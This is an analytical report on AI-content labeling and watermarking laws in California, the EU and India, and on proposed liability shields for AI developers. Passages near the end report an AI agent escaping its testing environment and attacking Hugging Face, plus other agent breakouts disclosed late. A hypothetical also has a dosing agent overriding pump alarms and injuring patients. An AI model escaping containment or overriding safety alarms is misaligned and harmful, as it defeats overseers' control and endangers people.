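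| | Visible label in the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Usually stays | Lost | Usually readable |
| Compression by a platform | Stays | Often lost | Usually readable, but weaker |
| Cropping | Lost if the label is in the cropped part | No longer matches the picture | Weaker |
| Another AI model rebuilds the picture | Often lost | Lost | Often lost |
| The tool adds no mark | Absent | Absent | Absent |

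A detector reads the metadata, looks for the watermark, or does both. A positive result is strong evidence that a particular tool produced the picture, but a negative result means much less, because the picture may be a real photograph, may have lost its mark, or may come from a tool that doesn't add one.

A positive detection result can also mislead. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can make a trivial change to it with an AI editor, which then attaches its mark. California's law addresses this by requiring the mark to indicate whether the AI system created or altered the content, and by exempting minor changes such as cropping or sharpening.

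### California's duty to mark

California passed SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, in 2024 and amended it in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from January to August 2, 2026 and added duties for other kinds of companies. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the version that took effect in August. It required companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users an optional visible label, and provide a free public detector. The duties do not cover text.

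SB 1000, which took effect when Newsom signed it on September 30, dropped the visible label after less than two months. One reason in the bill's text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, is that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. The bill also removed the million-user threshold, so the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

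The hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". These requirements apply only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The detector, which the act now calls a disclosure verification tool, must accept an uploaded file or a web address. It needs to recognize only the provider's own output, so someone with a suspicious picture might have to try several companies' tools. SB 1000 makes checking somewhat easier by letting a provider send users to another company's tool if that tool can read the provider's marks.

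The act requires companies to offer a detector and does not reward them for doing so. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a court counted a missing detector as one violation a day, the company would owe about $1.8 million a year, which is very little for a large AI developer. The total would be much higher if every unmarked image counted separately. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the act. A man who loses his savings to a cloned-voice scam therefore has no claim under it, but if he sues under another law, the act gives the company that made the voice no defense.

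No agency tests the detectors. Providers must collect feedback about how well their tools work and use it in "any attempt" to improve them, but the act does not require providers to try to improve the tools.

From January 1, 2027, the act also covers large platforms that distribute content. According to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms with more than two million monthly users must check what they distribute for provenance data, tell users when the data identify something as AI-made, and let them inspect the details. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes one of the laws signed that day as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". If that refers to AB 2713, it is an overstatement. The bill's ban on stripping provenance data applies only to large platforms that do so knowingly, and only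 as far as is technically feasible. These platforms may also ignore marks that do not follow a widely adopted standard, which probably includes a watermark that only its maker can read.

From January 1, websites that let people download AI models may not knowingly offer a model that adds no marks. The Build, a technical blog, identified a problem in a late draft of SB 1000 that remains in the final text. People who have downloaded a model can delete the step that adds the mark, so no such model can meet the act's requirement that marks be extraordinarily difficult to remove. Either the words about technical feasibility excuse these models altogether, or the act in effect bans them. The word "knowingly" also gives a hosting site a reason not to examine the models it offers, just as copyright law gives a video site a reason not to look for pirated clips.

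### The European code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect it as artificial. Businesses and other professional users must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but according to the European Commission (2026), providers had until December 2 to mark output from systems already on the market. Companies that violate Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

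Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and the Commission published it on June 10. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that, for providers, the code combines signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. By the time the duties began, 190 organizations had signed, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

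According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance only if the Commission, after consulting a board of national representatives, finds the code adequate. The signatures themselves are conditional on that finding. Even then, signatories are not deemed compliant, so the reward is weaker than in Britain, where Ofcom must treat a provider that follows the codes as complying.

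Signing the code mostly makes a company's dealings with regulators easier. Regulators will focus on whether a signatory follows the code. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that its measures are good enough, may have to compare them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. The benefits of signing apply only to Article 50, so someone harmed by a deepfake can still bring any claim national law allows.

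The duty and the code together have changed what at least one company does outside Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reports that Anthropic signed the code and began watermarking the output of its Claude models everywhere. Marking all output is probably simpler than working out which users are in Europe. Other signatories have reservations. Meta warned that the growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026).

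### India's condition for immunity

India's rules come closest to a tool-based safe harbor. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act protects platforms that exercise due diligence from liability for what users post. The government announced new duties concerning AI-generated content on February 10, 2026, and brought them into force ten days later. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes these duties as part of what platforms must do to keep their immunity.

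The rules cover realistic audio and visual material that people are likely to take for a real person or event. They don't cover text, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) notes. A large social media platform must ask users whether what they post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and clearly label anything synthetic (Chambers, 2026). Services for making such material must add a prominent label and permanent metadata with a unique identifier, and must not let anyone remove them. Platforms must take down unlawful content within three hours of receiving a valid order.

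Suppose a user posts a fake video of a bank's chief executive promoting an investment and declares it genuine. The declaration is worthless because anyone who wants to deceive viewers will also lie to the platform, just as a child may give a false age on a new phone. The platform must therefore rely on its own check. If the video has lost its identifying marks, the platform can only guess from how the video looks and sounds. If it misses the fake and a court later finds its checks inadequate, the platform could lose its immunity and face the victims' claims.

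This gives Indian platforms a much stronger reason to look for fakes than California gives a video site. It also encourages them to label too much, because a platform that misses a fake risks its immunity, while one that labels a genuine video of police violence as synthetic risks a complaint from the person who filmed it.

| | What a company must offer | Legal reward | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
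| California | Hidden marks and a free detector; from 2027, platforms must show standard marks | None, only penalties for failing | Public lawyers, if they sue |
| European Union | Machine-readable marks and disclosure of deepfakes | Signatories may rely on the code if the Commission finds it adequate | National authorities |
| India | User declarations, technical checks and labels | Platforms keep their immunity for users' posts | Courts, when someone disputes the immunity |

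### How much content ends up with a label

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators before any of these duties applied. Only 19 (38 percent) added an adequate machine-readable mark, and 9 (18 percent) added a visible label to deepfakes. These are shares of generators rather than images, so if the biggest services are more likely to add marks, the share of marked images was higher than 38 percent.

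Platforms then lose or ignore many of the marks. For an audit reported in *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025), Indicator published 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled about 30 percent of them. Google and Meta did not consistently label content from their own generators, which they should find easiest to recognize.

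A Washington Post test in October 2025 had a similar result. Reporters uploaded one fake video, made with OpenAI's Sora, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers look. One video is a very small sample, but Sora attached C2PA metadata to its videos, so the platforms had a standard record they could have read.

These tests probably understate how much generators mark their output today. Since then, the EU's duties have begun, and Google has been sharing its SynthID watermark with other developers. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. If several companies use the same watermark, one detector can read output from all of them, which would make it easier for a person to check a suspicious picture. Platforms have had less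 reason to improve in the United States, because California's duty to show the marks has not begun.

If 40 percent of synthetic images carry a mark and platforms show viewers 30 percent of those marks, which is close to the 2025 figures, then 12 percent of synthetic images appear with a label (0.40 × 0.30). Raising the share of images that are marked to 80 percent would increase that to only 24 percent, while raising the share of marks that platforms show to 90 percent would increase it to 36 percent. Both changes together would increase it to 72 percent. California's 2027 duty on platforms could therefore matter more than its duty on generators, as long as platforms can read the marks.

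### What viewers do with a label

Labels change what people believe, but they affect true claims as well as false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third of the effect of labeling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume the label meant that an AI had written everything without supervision.

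Labeling an AI-made picture in a hospital's vaccine leaflet lowers trust in the leaflet without preventing any deception. When the content is a swindler's fake video, a label may not lower trust enough. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched deepfake videos of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Some participants who accepted the warning still relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty. Each experiment had between 175 and 275 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

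A label helps only where the harm comes from deception. A woman shown in a fake nude image is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake, and she needs the removal procedures that the Take It Down Act created.

### The other 88 percent

Labeling some items can also change how people judge the unlabeled ones. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) named this the implied truth effect. If viewers know that someone is checking headlines for falsehoods, they may take a missing warning as a sign that a headline has passed the check. In one of their experiments, about 1,500 Americans said whether they would consider sharing true and false headlines. One group saw no warnings, a second saw a "false" stamp on some of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "true" stamp on some of the true ones.

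| Share of false headlines people would consider sharing | With a "false" stamp | Without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stamped any headlines | – | 29.8% |
| Some false headlines stamped | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Some false and some true headlines stamped | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The stamps cut sharing of the headlines that carried them by nearly half but raised sharing of unstamped false headlines. If the rates in the middle row stayed the same regardless of how many false headlines were stamped, stamping would reduce overall sharing of false headlines only when more than about 32 percent of them were stamped. At 12 percent, people would consider sharing 33.8 percent of false headlines, compared with 29.8 percent with no stamps.

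That calculation is probably too pessimistic for AI labels. The implied truth effect should shrink when labels are rare, because viewers have little reason to think anyone is checking. The stamps also marked headlines as false, which AI labels do not do. But the experiment shows that a small labeling program can do harm, and that evaluators cannot judge its success from the labeled items alone.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 realistic images, of which 300 are synthetic, and 36 of the synthetic ones (12 percent) are labeled. Of the 964 unlabeled images, 264, or about 27 percent, are synthetic. A viewer who knows these figures should lower her estimate of the probability that an unlabeled image is synthetic only from 30 to 27 percent.

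A viewer who believes that platforms label 90 percent of synthetic images will expect only 30 synthetic images among 730 unlabeled ones, and will put the chance that an unlabeled image is synthetic at about 4 percent. The actual chance is almost seven times as high. Widely advertising a labeling program while its coverage is low makes this mistake more likely. The mistake is also more harmful because people who make deceptive images have the most reason to remove the marks, so the 264 unlabeled synthetic images will include nearly all of the dangerous ones.

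In the bottom row of the headline experiment, some true headlines also carried a stamp, and people no longer treated a missing stamp as a sign of truth. This suggests a remedy for images, which is a signed record from the camera showing that a photograph is genuine. From January 1, 2028, California will require makers of cameras, phones and recorders to let users include such a record. Viewers would then ask why a picture has neither a label nor a camera record, although most genuine photographs will have neither for years.

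### Whether offering a detector should earn protection

None of the three laws protects a company from claims over harmful fakes just for offering a detector. An AI developer might still ask for such a safe harbor, and would have some good arguments. A developer cannot stop everyone who misuses an image generator, but it can make the images traceable. Journalists, banks and courts would use the detector even if ordinary viewers did not. Many people who spread fakes are also careless and use whatever popular tool is at hand, like the users who asked Grok to undress women.

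The main objection is that the people who do the most harm can choose tools that add no mark. The original code for Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, added a watermark that users could disable by deleting one line. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such images with downloadable models on their own computers. No safe harbor would change their behavior. Someone who anonymously modifies a model and posts it online does not need one either, because victims can rarely find anyone to sue. The protection would go to companies that victims can find, many of which already add marks.

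Detectors can identify fakes made with mainstream tools, but offering one to the public prevents little harm even from those fakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's generator produces 100 seriously harmful fakes in a year and 70 keep a readable mark. If someone checks 5 percent of those 70 in time, and 80 percent of the checks prevent the harm, the detector prevents harm from about 3 of the 100 fakes. The company probably has stronger precautions available, such as refusing to make realistic pictures of named people. If legal protection for offering the detector led the company to relax that refusal, and harmful fakes rose by even 5 percent, the safe harbor would do more harm than good.

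Labels would stop many more cases if platforms checked every upload automatically, because nobody would have to become suspicious first. With the same 70 readable marks, even labels that prevented only a third of the harm would stop about 23 cases. But most of this benefit comes from the platform's decision to check uploads and show the result, so rewarding the AI developer would reward the wrong company.

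A narrower safe harbor that protects companies only from claims over honest detection mistakes would be easier to justify. If a detector wrongly identifies a photojournalist's picture as AI-made, she could lose a sale or her reputation, and she might sue. Meta faced complaints about wrong labels in 2024, when photographers objected that Instagram had marked real photographs "Made with AI" after light editing, and it changed the wording to "AI info". The narrower protection would remove one reason to keep detectors private, though the law should then require a quick way to correct wrong results.

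## Bills to shield AI developers that publish safety documents

Unlike the labeling laws, two recent American bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits over what their models do. Under both, a developer qualifies mainly by publishing documents. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, covers mistakes that AI products make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them. Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, covers catastrophes. Neither has become law, so nobody can measure their effect on harm, but the texts are specific enough to show who would pay after an accident.

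### The RISE Act

Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a developer would be immune from civil liability for "errors" that its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Learned professionals have specialized training and a license, owe their clients a duty of care, and use their own judgment when they work with tools. The immunity would cover an AI product that misreads a scan for a radiologist, but not a chatbot that misreads the same scan for the patient at home.

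The developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. The first is a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers", which is a weak requirement if the whole industry discloses little. The second is the model specification, the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It includes the hidden prompt that a model receives before a user's question, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also clearly document the product's known limitations and failure modes for professionals.

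These disclosures are substantive. If a clinical assistant had a hidden prompt to favor one company's drugs, a doctor could read that prompt in the specification. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

The reward is also large. An "error" includes output that is false or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Failing to prevent foreseeable harm is the core of a negligence claim, so the immunity applies just where the developer would otherwise be liable for negligence. It does not cover recklessness (roughly, knowingly disregarding a serious risk) or willful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud.

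A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it learns on March 1 that its product misreads children's weights, and a child receives an overdose on March 20, it is still immune unless staying silent for that long was reckless. If it still has not updated the documents after March 31, it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update caused, so it could argue that an injured child's doctor would never have read the update. Because the 30 days start when the developer "discovers" the failure, it has a reason not to look for failures.

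No agency would check the documents. A court would examine them only if an injured client sued and the developer claimed immunity. The immunity would override "any claim arising under State law" over such an error, which might include a hospital's claim that the developer broke a promise in their contract.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office presents the bill as a way to keep professionals responsible for their own advice, and argues that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals can check an AI's answer before a client relies on it, which is a good reason to make them responsible for obvious mistakes. It is a weaker reason when the mistake is hard to see and only the developer can fix it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee,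 and Congress had not enacted it by its planned start date of December 1, 2025.

### Illinois SB 3444

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, Illinois bill SB 3444, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers of these models would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

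To qualify, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol on its website and follow it before releasing the model. At release, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing procedures, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. For each threshold, it includes an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may" take.

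The bill requires a developer to follow its protocol only until the model's release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release, but a developer that never did this monitoring would keep its immunity unless the neglect was reckless.

The wording also rewards vague promises. A developer that promises to test every record system its customers use loses the shield if it misses one, but it could hardly break a promise of "testing proportionate to risk."

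Several provisions make the conditions easier still:

- The developer may make "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, without giving reasons.
- It needs no protocol or report for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer with a similar protocol is deemed compliant if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.
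- It is also deemed compliant if it gives a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, under an agreement that lets the government publish information about released models.
- Complying with another state's similar law also counts.

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the European code for general-purpose models in 2025, so they would probably have qualified for the shield without taking on new obligations. The federal route to qualifying does not require the agency to find a model safe, or the developer to fix what the agency finds. British providers that follow Ofcom's codes are also deemed compliant, but families can still sue them, whereas deemed compliance in Illinois would have defeated the lawsuit.

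The bill would not require an audit of the protocol. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, but the developer can state that it will not use any. The only document the state attorney general would receive under the bill is a certificate from developers that take the federal route.

### One accident under both bills

A hypothetical accident shows how the shields would work. A developer sells hospitals an AI agent that manages drug doses, built on a model large enough for SB 3444 to cover. Each evening a pharmacist approves the agent's plan, and overnight the agent sends doses to the infusion pumps without anyone reviewing each one. When a hospital's records system switches to a new format, the agent misreads micrograms as milligrams, overrides the pumps' alarms, and gives patients a thousand times the right dose, seriously injuring 120 of them.

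The records company had announced the new format months earlier, and a careful developer would have tested the agent on it. This developer didn't think to, which is careless but not reckless. It published every document that either bill requires and followed its protocol until release. None of the documents mentions the flaw, because the RISE Act requires developers to disclose only known limitations and the Illinois protocol covers only the tests the developer chose to run.

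The losses average $2 million per patient, or $240 million in total. A jury would assign 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the hospital for leaving the pumps unwatched. The table assumes that each party pays only its own share, as in many states, and that every patient sues and wins, though usually only some injured people do.

| | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patients are left with |
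|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | $168 million | $72 million | $0 |
| RISE Act | $0 | $72 million | $168 million |
| SB 3444, 120 patients injured | $0 | $72 million | $168 million |
| SB 3444, 90 patients injured | $126 million | $54 million | $0 |

In some states, patients can collect the whole amount from any defendant whose share of fault is large enough. The hospital might then have to pay all $240 million under either bill, and could not recover the developer's share. The shield moves the loss to whoever else was involved, and to the victims if nobody else can pay.

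The last row shows that under SB 3444 the developer owes about $139 million if 99 patients are injured and nothing if 100 are. Its lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue that its product had injured more people. One option discussed in the private-governance framework is the opposite limit, with full immunity only below a threshold such as $500 million in damage.

The bills' protections also depend on opposite facts about human oversight. Under the RISE Act, the developer must show that a professional was using the agent, and the patients would answer that the pharmacist was asleep. SB 3444 requires the developer to show that nobody meaningfully intervened, which the patients would dispute by pointing to the plan that the pharmacist approved. A hospital that improved its supervision would strengthen the developer's immunity under the RISE Act and weaken it under SB 3444.

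A shield also changes what the developer does before the accident. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If testing the agent on the new format costs $2 million and lowers the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, it prevents $3.6 million of expected harm (1.5 percent of $240 million), so a careful company would run the test.

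Ordinary negligence law gives the developer an incentive to run the test, because the test lowers its expected liability by $2.52 million (1.5 percent of $168 million). With the shield, the test doesn't lower its liability at all. The developer would still have reason to protect its reputation and keep its customers, and for a large developer that might be enough. But if the developer skips the test, the expected harm rises by $3.6 million, and none of the documents listed in either bill offsets that increase.

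### Reasons for a shield

Supporters argue first that a developer should not be penalized for crimes that other people commit with its model. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Lawfare). Proskauer (2026) notes that this would serve a similar purpose to Section 230 but differs in form, because it would limit state penalties.

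The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, which have millions of lawful uses, but it does not fit the two bills well. The RISE Act protects developers when the product fails while someone is using it properly. SB 3444 protects them when a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, but also when a model acts on its own and there is no criminal to blame. Even when a criminal misuses a model, the developer may have been careless about making it refuse dangerous requests, and courts applying negligence law already consider how much the criminal's choice should reduce the developer's share of the liability.

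Supporters can also argue that some losses are too large for anyone to insure. If a company worth $20 billion caused a $500 billion catastrophe, liability beyond its assets would bankrupt it without giving it any more reason to be careful, and might discourage investors from funding it at all. But SB 3444's shield starts at 100 injuries or $1 billion in losses, far below what large developers can pay. Meta's settlement with the states guarantees more than $12 billion.

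The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear reactor operators owe after an accident, but it also requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund to compensate victims. A comparable law for AI would require developers to help fund compensation, as well as publish safety documents, in return for limited liability.

The third reason for these bills is to get disclosure that would not otherwise happen. This is a fair argument for the RISE Act, because few companies would publish their hidden prompts and instructions to raters without some reward. It is a poor argument for SB 3444, because state laws already require similar documents without giving immunity in return. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has a comparable law.

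### Why Illinois chose audits

OpenAI backed SB 3444. Its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the company supported approaches that reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

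Two law professors whom Munis interviewed also thought that the bill asked too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University noted that when someone does something highly dangerous, the law usually makes them pay for the harm however careful they were, without requiring proof of intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". He said developers would meet a very weak requirement and receive nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events.

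Another Illinois bill, HB 5044, went in the direction Lior described. It would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. EPIC (2026) testified for it in May.

SB 3444 never left committee. The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times. On May 22, 2026, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which usually means that a bill has stalled. OpenAI later disavowed the liability shield.

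On July 6 Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act applies to developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check every year that they comply. They must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

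| | RISE Act | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a Senate committee | Stalled in May 2026 | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| What the developer must publish | Model card, specification, documentation for professionals | Safety protocol, report at release | Safety framework, reports on models, audit report |
| Who checks | A court, if someone sues | A court, if someone sues | An independent auditor and the attorney general |
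| Legal result | Immunity for errors in professional use | Immunity for catastrophes | Penalties for violations, no immunity |

SB 315 does not change who pays after the pharmacy accident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it gives victims no new right to sue, but they keep their existing claims under state law. An audit report that found missing tests could help them prove carelessness. A developer may instead comply through an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires equally rigorous audits.

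NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks only whether a developer kept its own commitments, not whether they are adequate. Some existing frameworks promise only that the company "may" seek outside advice, which no auditor can test. The temptation to write vague promises, which weakened SB 3444, therefore remains, but vague promises harm the public less here because they do not give the developer immunity.

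The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One repeat violation would cost a company just above the revenue threshold at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Three technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that no certified auditors or settled safety standards yet exist. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that companies have until 2028 to prepare and that the audit requirement will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. Financial auditing standards also took decades to mature, so the first audit reports may be poor, but outsiders could still compare them with what the company promised.

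### Certification by private bodies

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a private-governance framework in 2025 under which a developer would have to pass a private certifier's audits, not just publish documents, to be shielded. The certifier could later withdraw that protection. The government would review each certifier periodically before renewing its license, and could revoke the license of one that ignored violations.

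His safe harbor covers only misuse by other people, so it would not protect the developer in the pharmacy accident, where nobody misused the agent. It would protect the developer if a nurse had tricked the agent into poisoning a patient, unless the developer had been grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, and in many states it is easier to prove than recklessness.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put much of this design into law. The state attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. Each organization would have had its own plan for limiting dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury and property damage, a broader reward than Ball's. The bill stalled in May 2025 in the state Senate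 Appropriations Committee, which had also stopped the bill on addictive social media design.

The main risk is that certifiers compete by being lenient. If meeting a strict certifier's standards costs a developer $20 million a year, meeting a lenient one's costs $5 million, and both certificates bring the same protection, developers will choose the lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies.

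Ball's answer is the threat to revoke a certifier's license, along with the damage to its reputation if a developer it approved causes a disaster. But a disaster would expose a lenient certifier only after the harm was done. To catch one earlier, the government would need experts who can judge the audits, and its shortage of such experts is one of the main reasons for using private certifiers. Making certifiers pay part of the damages when a model they approved causes harm would give them a stronger reason to be strict, though fewer organizations would want the job.

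A single certifier would avoid this competition. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers fund one standards body to review models under federal oversight. According to Claims Journal, he compared it to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers could still press the body they fund to go easy on them, but they could not leave for a more lenient one.

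### The federal turn toward liability

After the March proposal to limit state penalties, the Trump administration defended liability in early fall. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that safety is best guaranteed if AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He also warned Congress to be wary of AI leaders who ask for exemptions (Wright, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, 2026). A week later he told the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (quoted in Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

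The two positions may be compatible, because the March proposal concerned other people's crimes, while Bessent was talking about what the companies themselves build. But the second problem had become hard to ignore that summer, after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, while experts warned that American law may not cover attacks by agents that act on their own. A hacked company would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the agent's actions, and computer-crime laws generally require a person who intended to break in. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. SB 3444 would have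 settled part of that conflict in developers' favor by protecting them when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Some Democrats instead want to make it easier for people harmed by new AI systems to sue developers for damages. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would do this. The description fits the CLAIM Act, a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

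### Protection for reporting incidents

In late September President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By November it was considering a reward for reporting instead.

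The task force met in private on November 12, and accounts differ on which companies would get legal protection. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese report based on an unnamed official, describes a plan to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Federal agencies would limit regulatory penalties for at least the next 12 months, because the task force thought the old enforcement triggers were outdated and discouraged companies from sharing information. The administration's statement, as given in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), mentions legal protection only for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. For AI developers, it mentions national reporting standards.

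*美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a December summary in Korean of a Bloomberg story, describes a planned presidential memorandum with a safe harbor for people and companies that voluntarily report security flaws or incidents to repair or prevent damage. The safe harbor would include incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies would have 12 months to adopt the change. Companies would remain responsible for cleaning up after an incident and preventing another.

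Unlike the RISE Act or SB 3444, the memorandum would not affect private claims, because a president can tell agencies to hold back their own penalties but cannot cancel other people's right to sue. The memorandum would expand on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about digital threats. The 2015 law also shields defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). These protections apply to tool claims because they cover lawsuits over the monitoring and sharing themselves. The law lapsed temporarily in 2025, and its current extension runs only until December 11, 2026.

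Some evidence suggests that developers need pressure to report incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts by their agents. The Express Tribune reports that they often took weeks or months to do so, and that outside researchers had discovered some of the breakouts first.

Penalties can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose an incident would bring a $50 million regulatory penalty, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone else will discover it. A company that reports pays $50 million, while one that stays quiet expects to pay $15 million. A small fine for failing to report changes little. SB 315's maximum of $1 million for a first violation raises the expected cost of staying quiet by only $300,000.

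If regulators capped the penalty at $12 million for companies that report, reporting would become the cheaper choice. The cap would also lower a company's expected cost of an incident from $15 million to $12 million, a modest loss of deterrence in return for learning about every such incident. A $1 million cap would also get companies to report, but it would remove most of their reason to prevent incidents. Regulators could instead make discovery more likely, for example by protecting employees who report, as SB 315 does.

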